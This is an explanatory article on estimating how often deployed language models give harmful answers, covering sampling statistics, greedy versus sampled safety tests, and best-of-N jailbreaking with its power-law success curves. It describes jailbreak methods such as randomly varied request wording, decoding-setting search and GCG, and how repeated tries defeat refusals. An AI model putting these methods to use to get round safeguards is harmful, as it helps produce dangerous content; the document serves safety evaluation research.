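# Estimating how often a deployed language model produces harmful output

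## What is being measured, and how small a rate a test can see

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid other harmful output, which makes harmful answers rare but still possible. Because a model picks words partly at random, the same request can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer.

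How often a deployed model produces harmful output is hard to estimate from a test. A developer can collect thousands of answers before release, or millions with effort, but the model may give billions a day once it is deployed, so harmful answers too rare to appear in the test can still appear in use. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that no trial patient suffered, as do engineers with parts that almost never break, and much of the mathematics comes from their work.

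### From token probabilities to a harmful answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a marker that ends the answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, express the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the query and the preceding tokens.

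The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the answer gets longer. If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion. One particular harmful wording therefore usually adds very little to the chance of harm. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all possible harmful answers, and there are far too many to add up directly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of 200 tokens. The sum has to be estimated from a sample of answers instead.

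Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at every step, so a given query always gets the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make unlikely tokens rarer, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. If the model gives 98% to a token that begins a refusal and 2% to one that begins a harmful answer, the 2% falls to about 0.4% at temperature 0.7 and about 0.04% at 0.5.

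A harm probability applies to a model at a particular temperature. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt, they got no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. These counts are too small to prove much by themselves, but one would expect more harmful answers at the higher temperature for a request that the model normally refuses.

An output counts as harmful if a stated judge labels it harmful. The judge may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, to several models and graded the answers with a classifier. The classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the harm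 probabilities for the same models would have been the same or higher. Under the definition that Nazeri and colleagues adopt, later text cannot undo a harmful passage, so an answer that gives dangerous instructions and then apologises for them is still harmful. Judges also make mistakes, which distort low rates more than high ones.

### Four numbers that look alike

There are at least four different measures of harmful output, and they are easy to confuse because all are percentages or small fractions.

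The query-level harm probability is the long-run share of a model's answers to a single query that the judge would label harmful. The query, model and temperature are fixed, so all of the randomness is in the sampled answers. Angell and colleagues call this probability query risk.

Many safety tests instead report the share of test queries whose greedy answer is harmful. Each answer is scored as harmful or not. Greedy answers involve no randomness, so repeating the run 10,000 times would add no information.

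The deployment rate is the share of all answers in real use that are harmful. It averages the query-level harm probability over the queries users send, so common queries weigh more than rare ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports both forecast and measured rates of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in production, as incidents of misbehaviour per 100,000 answers.

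Worst-query risk is the largest query-level harm probability among a given number of queries. Any estimate of it has to state the number of queries, because the maximum grows as more are included. Suppose one query in 10,000 gets a harmful answer more than half the time. A test of 300 random queries has a 97% chance of including none of these, while a million user queries will include about a hundred.

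Two invented tests show how much these numbers can differ. Each has 1,000 queries, which users send equally often. Every query outside the first row of the table has a harm probability of zero.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky queries | 10, each with a harm probability of 0.01 | 1, with a harm probability of 0.02 |
| Greedy answers to the risky queries | All harmless | Harmful |
| Share of queries with a harmful greedy answer | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
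| Average harm probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected harmful answers per million sampled | 100 | 20 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding gives no harmful answers on Test A, yet in use its queries would lead to five times as many harmful answers as Test B's. On Test B, greedy decoding overstates the average rate by a factor of fifty, because it scores the one risky query as 100% harmful when only 2% of the sampled answers to that query are harmful.

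That last case can arise from ordinary token probabilities. Suppose an answer is harmful only if it takes the likelier of two tokens at six successive points, each time with probability 0.52, and every other token is nearly certain. Greedy decoding takes the likelier token all six times, while a sampled answer does so with probability 0.52⁶, or about 0.02. A low temperature is therefore not a general safeguard. As the temperature approaches zero, the harm probability falls to zero for the ten queries in Test A but rises to 1 for the query in Test B.

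### The chance of at least one failure

Let pᵢ be the harm probability of the i-th query. Its answer is harmless with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the software samples each answer afresh, the chance that all n answers are harmless is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is what is left:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The expected number of harmful answers is the sum of the pᵢ, which is different from the chance of at least one. With a million queries a day and a harm probability of one in a million for each, the expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average is still one because about 26% of days have two or more harmful answers, which offsets the 37% that have none. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but put the chance at about 1 because they multiply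 n by p, an approximation that works only when the product is far below 1. Over a week the distinction hardly matters, since the chance of at least one harmful answer exceeds 99.9%.

A large chatbot receives far more than a million queries a day. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by academic economists and OpenAI staff, gives a similar figure in its opening lines, as quoted by National Review, of 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. The traffic has probably grown since, because both counts date from when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) refers to more than 1 billion people using it.

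If a model answers 3 billion messages a day, a deployment rate of one harmful answer in a million means about 3,000 harmful answers daily. A rate of one in a billion means an average of three a day, and a 95% chance of at least one on any given day.

### From a count of failures to a rate

The obvious way to estimate such a rate is plain Monte Carlo, which means sampling answers in the ordinary way, having the judge label them, and dividing the number of harmful ones by the total. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001. A second batch of 10,000 might well contain six or fifteen, so the estimate needs a margin of error.

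The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a range for the true rate. If a test finds ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.00048 to 0.0018. The lower end is the rate at which a count of ten or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count of ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The expected number of harmful answers in 10,000 is about five at the lower end and about eighteen at the upper end. If testers repeatedly built intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

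With ten failures, the upper end of the interval is about four times the lower end. With one failure in 10,000, the interval runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, a factor of more than 200. With no failures, the lower end is zero however long the clean run lasts. Nazeri and colleagues consider this a serious shortcoming for well-trained models, because they expect the harm probability to be above zero and plain sampling at any practical scale often cannot show that it is.

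The upper end still carries information after a clean run, and a well-known shortcut gives it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It comes from setting the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to 95% and solving for p, which gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At that rate the expected number of failures is three and the chance of seeing none is about 5%, and any higher rate would make that chance smaller.

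The rule has long been standard in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its regulatory use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The review also notes that regulatory guidance favours using the rule to assign a frequency to such a side effect, which can make it look more common than it is. The same caution applies to language models, because 3/n is only an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval even after a clean run, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, so their upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

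If a tester samples one answer to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a typical benchmark, and all are harmless, the rule puts the average harm probability over those requests below about 1%. The result does not show that the probability is any lower than that. A model that fails on one such request in a thousand would pass this test 73% of the time, and one that fails on one in 100,000 would pass 99.7% of the time. Over a million requests, the first model would give about 1,000 harmful answers and the second about ten.

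Both the interval and the rule of three assume that the tests are independent and share the same chance of failure. Fresh samples from a single query meet those conditions. A deployment rate is harder to estimate because it involves both sources of variation that Angell and colleagues distinguish, the inputs and the outputs. If 1% of queries have a harm probability of 0.01 and the rest have none, the deployment rate is 1 in 10,000. If a tester draws 100 of these queries at random and samples 10,000 answers to each, there is a 37% chance that none of the queries is risky and all million answers are harmless. Applying the rule of three to those answers would wrongly put the deployment rate below 3 in a million, when it is more than thirty times higher. A million answers to a million separately drawn queries would have contained about a hundred failures. Even with independent draws, the upper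 bound holds only for conditions like those of the test.

### What plain sampling costs

To compare two models or tell whether a fix has worked, a developer often needs a sufficiently precise estimate of the rate, not just an upper bound. The standard error of a plain Monte Carlo estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is close to 1/√(np) for small p. Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the sample contains. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, however small the rate is.

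At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, seeing a hundred failures takes about 10 million samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from the standard error. The paper studies wrong answers to arithmetic problems, not harmful output, but the calculation is the same. With p = 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of 10⁻⁶, n is about 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)², or 10⁷. Cutting the relative error from 10% to 1% would take a hundred times as many samples, or a billion.

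| Rate | Clean samples needed to put the rate below this value, with 95% confidence | Samples needed to estimate it with 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

Each sample requires a full run of the model and a verdict from the judge. A deployment rate needs only one set of samples, so 10 million samples can be spread over 10 million queries. Estimating the probability of harm for each query takes more, because every query needs its own set. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the 313 StrongREJECT requests would need 10 million samples each, or more than 3 billion in total.

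Angell and colleagues were able to sample 10,000 answers per request. With that many samples, a request whose answers are harmful 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is just under 10%.

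## One greedy answer compared with ten thousand sampled answers

Angell and colleagues sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used the requests as written, without jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). For each request they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, or more than 3 million sampled answers per model. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

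| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampled answers to the same request can differ widely. When asked how to make a convincing fake ID or passport, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one answer. In another, it noted that fake IDs are illegal and then listed general steps for making one. The classifier gave that answer 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

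The greedy column counts requests whose single greedy answer is harmful. The sampled column scores each request by the worst of its 10,000 answers, so it is an attack success rate at N, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer within N attempts. A request with one harmful answer in 10,000 adds as much to this rate as a request with 9,000, so the rate doesn't measure the share of answers that are harmful. The classifier also has 10,000 chances per request to mislabel a harmless answer.

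A success rate of this kind puts only very loose limits on the rate of harmful answers. If each of the requests in Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% got exactly one harmful answer, about 1 in 13,500 of all its sampled answers was harmful. If every answer to those requests was harmful, the share was 74%. The greedy figure of 1.6% lies between these extremes, about 200 times above the lower one. The table therefore doesn't show whether greedy decoding understates or overstates the rate, but it does show that a harmless greedy answer is poor evidence that a model never answers a request harmfully.

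Angell and colleagues also report that the number of samples changes which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. This would happen if Qwen answered a small set of requests harmfully often, while Llama answered a larger set harmfully but rarely. Qwen could then give harmful answers more often overall, even though Llama has the higher figure in the table.

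The greedy column can't show this reversal, because the two models tie at five requests each. Apart from that tie, both columns put the five models in the same order. This agreement only weakly supports greedy rankings, because Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B gave just three harmful answers and one, respectively, and another 313 requests could easily reverse their order. All five models are also small by current standards, so their percentages can't be used to estimate the rates of today's leading chatbots.

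### More tries or different decoding?

Angell and colleagues changed both the decoding method and the number of answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of answers in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested Llama 2-7B on 50 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one answer per request, none of the 50 requests succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half got at least one answer that a Qwen3 model judged harmful using StrongREJECT's criteria. All 50 succeeded according to a cruder judge, which counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but the answers included incoherent and unrelated text.

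The Qwen3 judge's results of 0% and 50% could both come from a low harm probability that is the same for every request. If that probability were 0.7% per answer, a single pass over 50 requests would contain no harmful answers about 70% of the time, while a hundred answers per request would include a harmful one for about half of the requests. Fifty single answers are too few to detect a rate below a few percent, and the 50% figure counts requests with at least one harmful answer in a hundred. The jump from 0% to 50% therefore need not mean that the single answers were misleading.

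Decoding can still matter by itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) describes a jailbreak prompt whose greedy answer was safe, although three of the sixteen answers collected for it were harmful. That suggests a harm probability of about 19%, at which a user who asks sixteen times has a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But sixteen answers are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the harm probability runs from about 4% to 46%, and at the lower end the chance of at least one harmful answer in sixteen tries is just under one half.

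Joshi and colleagues chose this prompt as an illustration, so it shows that such prompts exist but not how common they are. They also tabulate results for seven models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose success rate rises from 3% with greedy decoding to 28% with eight samples. But the caption describes these results as coming from "our simulations", so they are weak evidence about the models themselves.

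Their broader claim is that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk. Their index of this underestimate takes the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in k samples, subtracts the share whose greedy answer is harmful, and divides the difference by the first share. The index grows with k even if the model stays the same, because more samples can only raise the chance that at least one is harmful. It is a fair measure if the danger is a user who keeps pressing the regenerate button, but it doesn't show how badly a greedy test misjudges the probability that a single sampled answer is harmful.

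### Repeating the same test at several temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, first posted December 2025 and revised October 2026), Larsen tested how often a model's verdict changes when a request is repeated. He gave 876 harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He ran each request at four temperatures, using five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) at each one. This produced 20 answers per request and model, and 70,080 in all.

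A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counts a request as flipped if its answers don't all get the same label. The table gives the share of requests that flipped across the five runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
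| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

On average, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 was the most stable setting for every model. Across all 20 runs, between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Like the success rates above, a flip rate tends to rise as testers add runs.

Many flips involve borderline answers. The average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than those in any other category, while all 15 requests about self-harm met his threshold for stability. Some of the instability may therefore come from unclear rules about what a model should refuse.

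Answers can flip even at temperature 0, where the same request should always get the same answer, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Joshi and colleagues explain that servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. In Larsen's runs, Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

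The flip rates at temperature 0 reflect both rounding effects and an inconsistent judge. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical answers to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama, this happened with one request in 643.

Larsen also estimated how often a single test of Llama 3.1 8B gets a request wrong, by comparing one run's label with the majority label over all the runs. The two disagreed for 7.5% of requests with the temperatures pooled, 9.7% at temperature 1, and 1.3% at temperature 0. He concludes that one run is enough for greedy decoding, while higher temperatures need three or more.

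That advice holds only if the aim is to find the most common label. The 1.3% comes from comparing greedy runs with each other, so it doesn't show that a greedy answer matches what users would get at temperature 1. The majority label can also hide harm if, for example, two of five answers comply and three refuse. The label is then refusal, even though the harm probability could be 40%. Five runs are also too few to detect rare failures reliably, since a request with a 1% harm probability would give five harmless answers 95% of the time.

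### How the criticism developed, and whom it fits

Before these experiments, Huang, Gupta and colleagues had searched for decoding settings that would get models to answer unsafe prompts, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). According to Angell and colleagues, this search alone was enough to get unsafe answers, so a safety result at one setting may not hold at another.

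A year later, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed testing the whole distribution of answers. Much of their work concerns unlearning, or training a model to lose particular information. One of their test models had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked, but sampled answers still contained the information. Sampling also let them put an upper confidence limit on the chance of a leak, which a greedy answer can't provide. That limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions, though the true chances may be lower.

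They applied the same approach to harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. In their examples, they sampled 1,024 answers to a single request and scored each for toxicity. For all three models they tested, the average score was higher than the greedy answer's score. The average doesn't grow with the number of tries, as a success rate after many attempts does, so it is more direct evidence that the greedy answer understates toxicity. However, this evidence comes from very few requests.

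Two members of that team also worked on *Position*, a wider critique that appeared in March 2025 and later at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In it, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) call greedy decoding the dominant setup in research on how well models withstand attacks. They object that chatbots normally sample their answers, so a greedy test examines a setting that most users never encounter. They also want researchers to keep results from a single attempt strictly separate from results that allow many attempts. This matters because a reader could easily take both columns of Angell and colleagues' table for failure rates.

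Greedy tests have remained common in academic work. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of safety failures in multiple-choice questions, sets the temperature to 0 wherever possible "to reduce sampling variance". Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, says that broad safety benchmarks usually take one answer per prompt, often at temperature 0. Angell and colleagues do point to several studies of misaligned behaviour that draw hundreds of answers per prompt, but doubt that even this is enough.

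This evidence comes from academic papers and public benchmarks, and AI companies may test their models differently before release. For GPT-5.4, for example, OpenAI forecast incidents per 100,000 answers. Whether the criticism applies to a system card, the safety report a company publishes with a model, depends on how many answers the testers generated per prompt and at what temperature. Without those two facts, a percentage could be the harmful share of greedy answers, the harmful share of sampled answers, or a success rate after many attempts.

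### What greedy tests do well

The most obvious advantage of greedy tests is that they are easy to repeat. Larsen's results support this, although rounding prevents exact repetition. A developer who changes the software that runs a model can use greedy tests before and after to check whether the change affected safety, with little interference from random draws.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) uses greedy decoding in this way. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one propose several tokens at a time for the large one to check. Across 48,072 samples, the study found almost no effect on safety. The largest difference, on a standard scale for comparing two proportions, was 0.024, or about 1.2 percentage points for rates near 50%. The paper limits its claim to temperature 0, one version of one serving program, two model families and six benchmarks,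 and warns against assuming the same result at higher temperatures.

Greedy answers can also be good enough for a conclusion that averages over many requests. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests whether a score computed from a model's internal activity can predict which jailbreaks succeed. With greedy answers, the score did worse than chance, tending to rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. Its result for a Llama model was 0.220, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study then repeated the tests with five sampled answers per request at temperature 1. The result against the success rates estimated from those samples was 0.206, so the conclusion held.

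The same data show that single answers are much less reliable for finding differences between models on particular requests. Three models' greedy outcomes disagreed on 64% of the requests. The study took the fifteen sampled outcomes for each request, five from each model, and shuffled them among the models. Shuffling removes any real difference between the models, yet the average disagreement was still 54%. Random sampling alone would therefore produce about 85% of the original disagreement.

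Comparing only greedy answers can also miss differences between unlearning methods. Scholten and colleagues found pairs of methods that leaked the same amount of information in their greedy answer to a question but had clearly different distributions of sampled answers.

Another argument for greedy tests is that they take less compute. Ten thousand answers per request is a lot for a university group to generate, and Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can try more ideas when each experiment takes less compute. In some tests, though, generating answers uses only a small part of the compute. One widely used attack, GCG, searches for a string of text that breaks a model's refusals. Beyer and colleagues calculate that, with its default settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times for each request before the tester generates one answer. Producing a 500-token answer takes 500 runs,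 so a hundred answers would take 50,000, about a fifth as many as the search.

### Can a greedy test estimate a rate?

None of these advantages makes a greedy test a sound way to estimate how often a sampled answer is harmful. The test scores each request as 1 if its greedy answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Call this score gᵢ, and let pᵢ be the request's harm probability at the temperature users get. As an estimate of the average harm probability over n requests, the test has an error of

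[(g₁ − p₁) + (g₂ − p₂) + … + (gₙ − pₙ)] / n

A sampled answer to request i is harmful with probability pᵢ. Using only the greedy answer underestimates this probability by pᵢ if that answer is harmless and overestimates it by 1 − pᵢ if it is harmful. The average over all requests is right only if these errors cancel. Testing more requests of the same kind makes the average vary less, but it doesn't remove the error.

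If the tester instead samples one answer per request at the users' temperature, each answer is harmful with probability pᵢ. The share of harmful answers is correct on average, and the test takes as much compute as a greedy one. That share may still be far off in any one run. In Test A from the first section, where ten of 1,000 queries each have a harm probability of 0.01, about nine runs in ten would contain no harmful answers. Pooling many runs would bring the estimate close to the true average of 1 in 10,000, while greedy runs would keep producing an estimate of zero.

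Measurements at different temperatures suggest that greedy decoding can either understate or overstate how often a model produces harmful output. Broadwater sampled 100 answers per prompt from one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, and counted harmful answers and failures to refuse. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. A greedy test of this model would therefore underestimate the rate at temperature 1 by about a quarter. In Larsen's study, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, so greedy decoding would overstate the rate at that temperature. Larsen suggests that answers at high temperature may sometimes be too incoherent to help with the request. For two of the unlearning methods that Scholten and colleagues tested, the greedy score matched the sampled average.

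Broadwater goes further and concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate the failure rate, but his own statistical model doesn't support this. The model treats every answer as an independent draw with a fixed chance of failure. Under that assumption, one sampled answer per prompt gives the right rate on average, though with more noise. The share of prompts that have failed at least once does grow with the number of samples, so a test with few samples will miss many of the prompts that fail only occasionally, but this doesn't bias its estimate of the overall rate.

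In these examples, the greedy error is modest because failures are fairly common. When failures are rare, a greedy test can miss all of them, as it does in Test A.

Testers can sample answers and still keep their results mostly reproducible. They can record the random seeds, as *Measuring the Wrong Thing* did, so that others can repeat the draws, apart from small rounding effects. They can also save the answers so that others can check the judge's labels without running the model again.

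## Best-of-N jailbreaking and how success grows with repeated attempts

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker uses a program to send randomly varied versions of a request until a judge labels an answer harmful or the program has made N tries. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is an attack success rate at N, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment, but here the wording varies as well as the sampling.

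Tens of thousands of tries per request take a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for a formula that predicts the success rate after many tries from tests with fewer. Their formulas work fairly well for predicting up to about ten times as many tries as were tested. Researchers disagree about how the success rate grows beyond that.

### What ten thousand tries found

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on the leading chatbots of the time. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, set the temperature to 1 and allowed up to 10,000 versions of each request. GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer to 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. When they sent each request once in its original wording, Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none.

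Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within the first 100 versions, and the next 9,900 added only 37 percentage points.

Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer and removed the judge's false alarms. This made the final figures more reliable but slightly distorted the curves, because a false alarm could stop the attempts on a request that might have succeeded later. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N.

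"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" also tests the effect of varied wording by comparing it with sending the original wording 500 times at temperature 1. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied versions succeeded on 24% of the requests, about 3.5 times as many as 500 repetitions of the original, which implies roughly 7% for the repetitions. With GPT-4o, varied wording succeeded on 22 times as many requests as repetition. A test that resamples fixed requests can therefore greatly understate how often an attacker would succeed by making trivial changes.

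The opposite experiment kept the varied wording but lowered the temperature to 0. Over 10,000 attempts on text, the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the wording can therefore make up for much of the randomness lost at temperature 0.

Hughes and colleagues then sampled 100 more answers to each version that had worked. At temperature 1, an average of about 30% of the new answers to text requests were harmful. That figure is probably higher than it would be for a typical version, because only versions that had already succeeded once were included. Still, slightly changing the wording of a request can raise the probability of a harmful answer from near zero to 30%.

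In the rest of this section, p is the chance that one try at a request produces a harmful answer when the program picks a new version of the request at random and samples one answer. It is an average over all the versions the program might send. A request is "unbroken" after N tries if none of them produced a harmful answer.

### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula with two constants described most of their results:

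−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate at N, expressed as a fraction, and log is the natural logarithm. This relation is a power law, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests that are unbroken. For example, if 95% have broken, −log(0.95) is about 0.051 and the unbroken share is 0.05. The formula then means that each tenfold increase in N divides the unbroken share by about the same number.

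Later estimates from the same data are a = 3.436 and b = 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With these values, ten times as many tries cut −log(ASR) roughly in half. The formula gives success rates of 44% at 100 tries and 82% at 10,000, compared with the measured 41% and 78%. Extra tries reduced −log(ASR) more slowly for Gemini 1.5 Pro (b = 0.256) and faster for GPT-4o mini (b = 0.492).

Hughes and colleagues tested forecasting by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the success rate at 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates, and in a safety test underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

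### Why a power law appears

The fit is puzzling because no single request should follow a power law. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. At p = 0.01, this chance is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to averaging over items. Their team, which overlaps with that of Hughes and colleagues, used the same jailbreak data, as well as data from small language models repeatedly attempting mathematics problems. In both datasets, each item followed an exponential curve, while the average usually followed a power law.

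Requests with a high p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, tend to be broken early, so those that remain mostly have a low p. N attempts will probably break a request if its p is far above 1/N, but not if it is far below. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/N, and if that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, so does the unbroken share.

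The calculation is exact if we use a Beta distribution, which describes a quantity p between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have a p near zero.

To find the unbroken share, average (1 − p)^N over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result has the same form as before:

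Unbroken share = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the Beta function, the integral of p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) over p from 0 to 1. For large N, the ratio is approximately Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The power law's exponent is therefore set by α, the parameter that governs how many requests have a p near zero.

The sum is especially simple for α = 1 and β = 99, which give an average p of 1%. The density is 99 × (1 − p)^98, and the unbroken share is

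∫ 99 × (1 − p)^(98+N) dp = 99 / (99 + N)

After 1,000 tries, that leaves 9.0% of requests without a successful jailbreak. The rough argument above gives nearly the same answer, 9.4%, which is the share of requests in this distribution with a p below 1 in 1,000.

The table compares three invented sets of requests. In each set, the average p is 1%.

| Tries per request | Success if every p is 1% | Success with Beta(1, 99) | Success with Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
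|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 66% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

These sets are indistinguishable with one try per request and barely distinguishable with ten. At 1,000 tries, their success rates range from 66% to nearly 100%. Success grows more slowly when requests vary more in difficulty, because a few easy requests account for much of the average success rate and many others are very hard.

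The argument does not depend on the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. If no request has a p below some positive minimum, for instance, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially instead.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B, an exception in the data, was jailbroken faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries. The set contained no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the growth in success.

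Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis treats the tries as independent and equal in number, which is not quite right for the jailbreak data. Hughes and colleagues sent tries in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so for most requests the data show how long the first success took, not how many of 10,000 tries succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which does not affect their proofs, in an appendix. They suspect it is why two ways of estimating the exponent agree less well for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems.

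They also suggest two reasons why the required spread of difficulty is so common. People who build benchmarks avoid making every item too easy or too hard, and researchers are more likely to write about a neat power law than a messy curve. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects the choice of requests, and a different list could produce a different curve for the same model.

### Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

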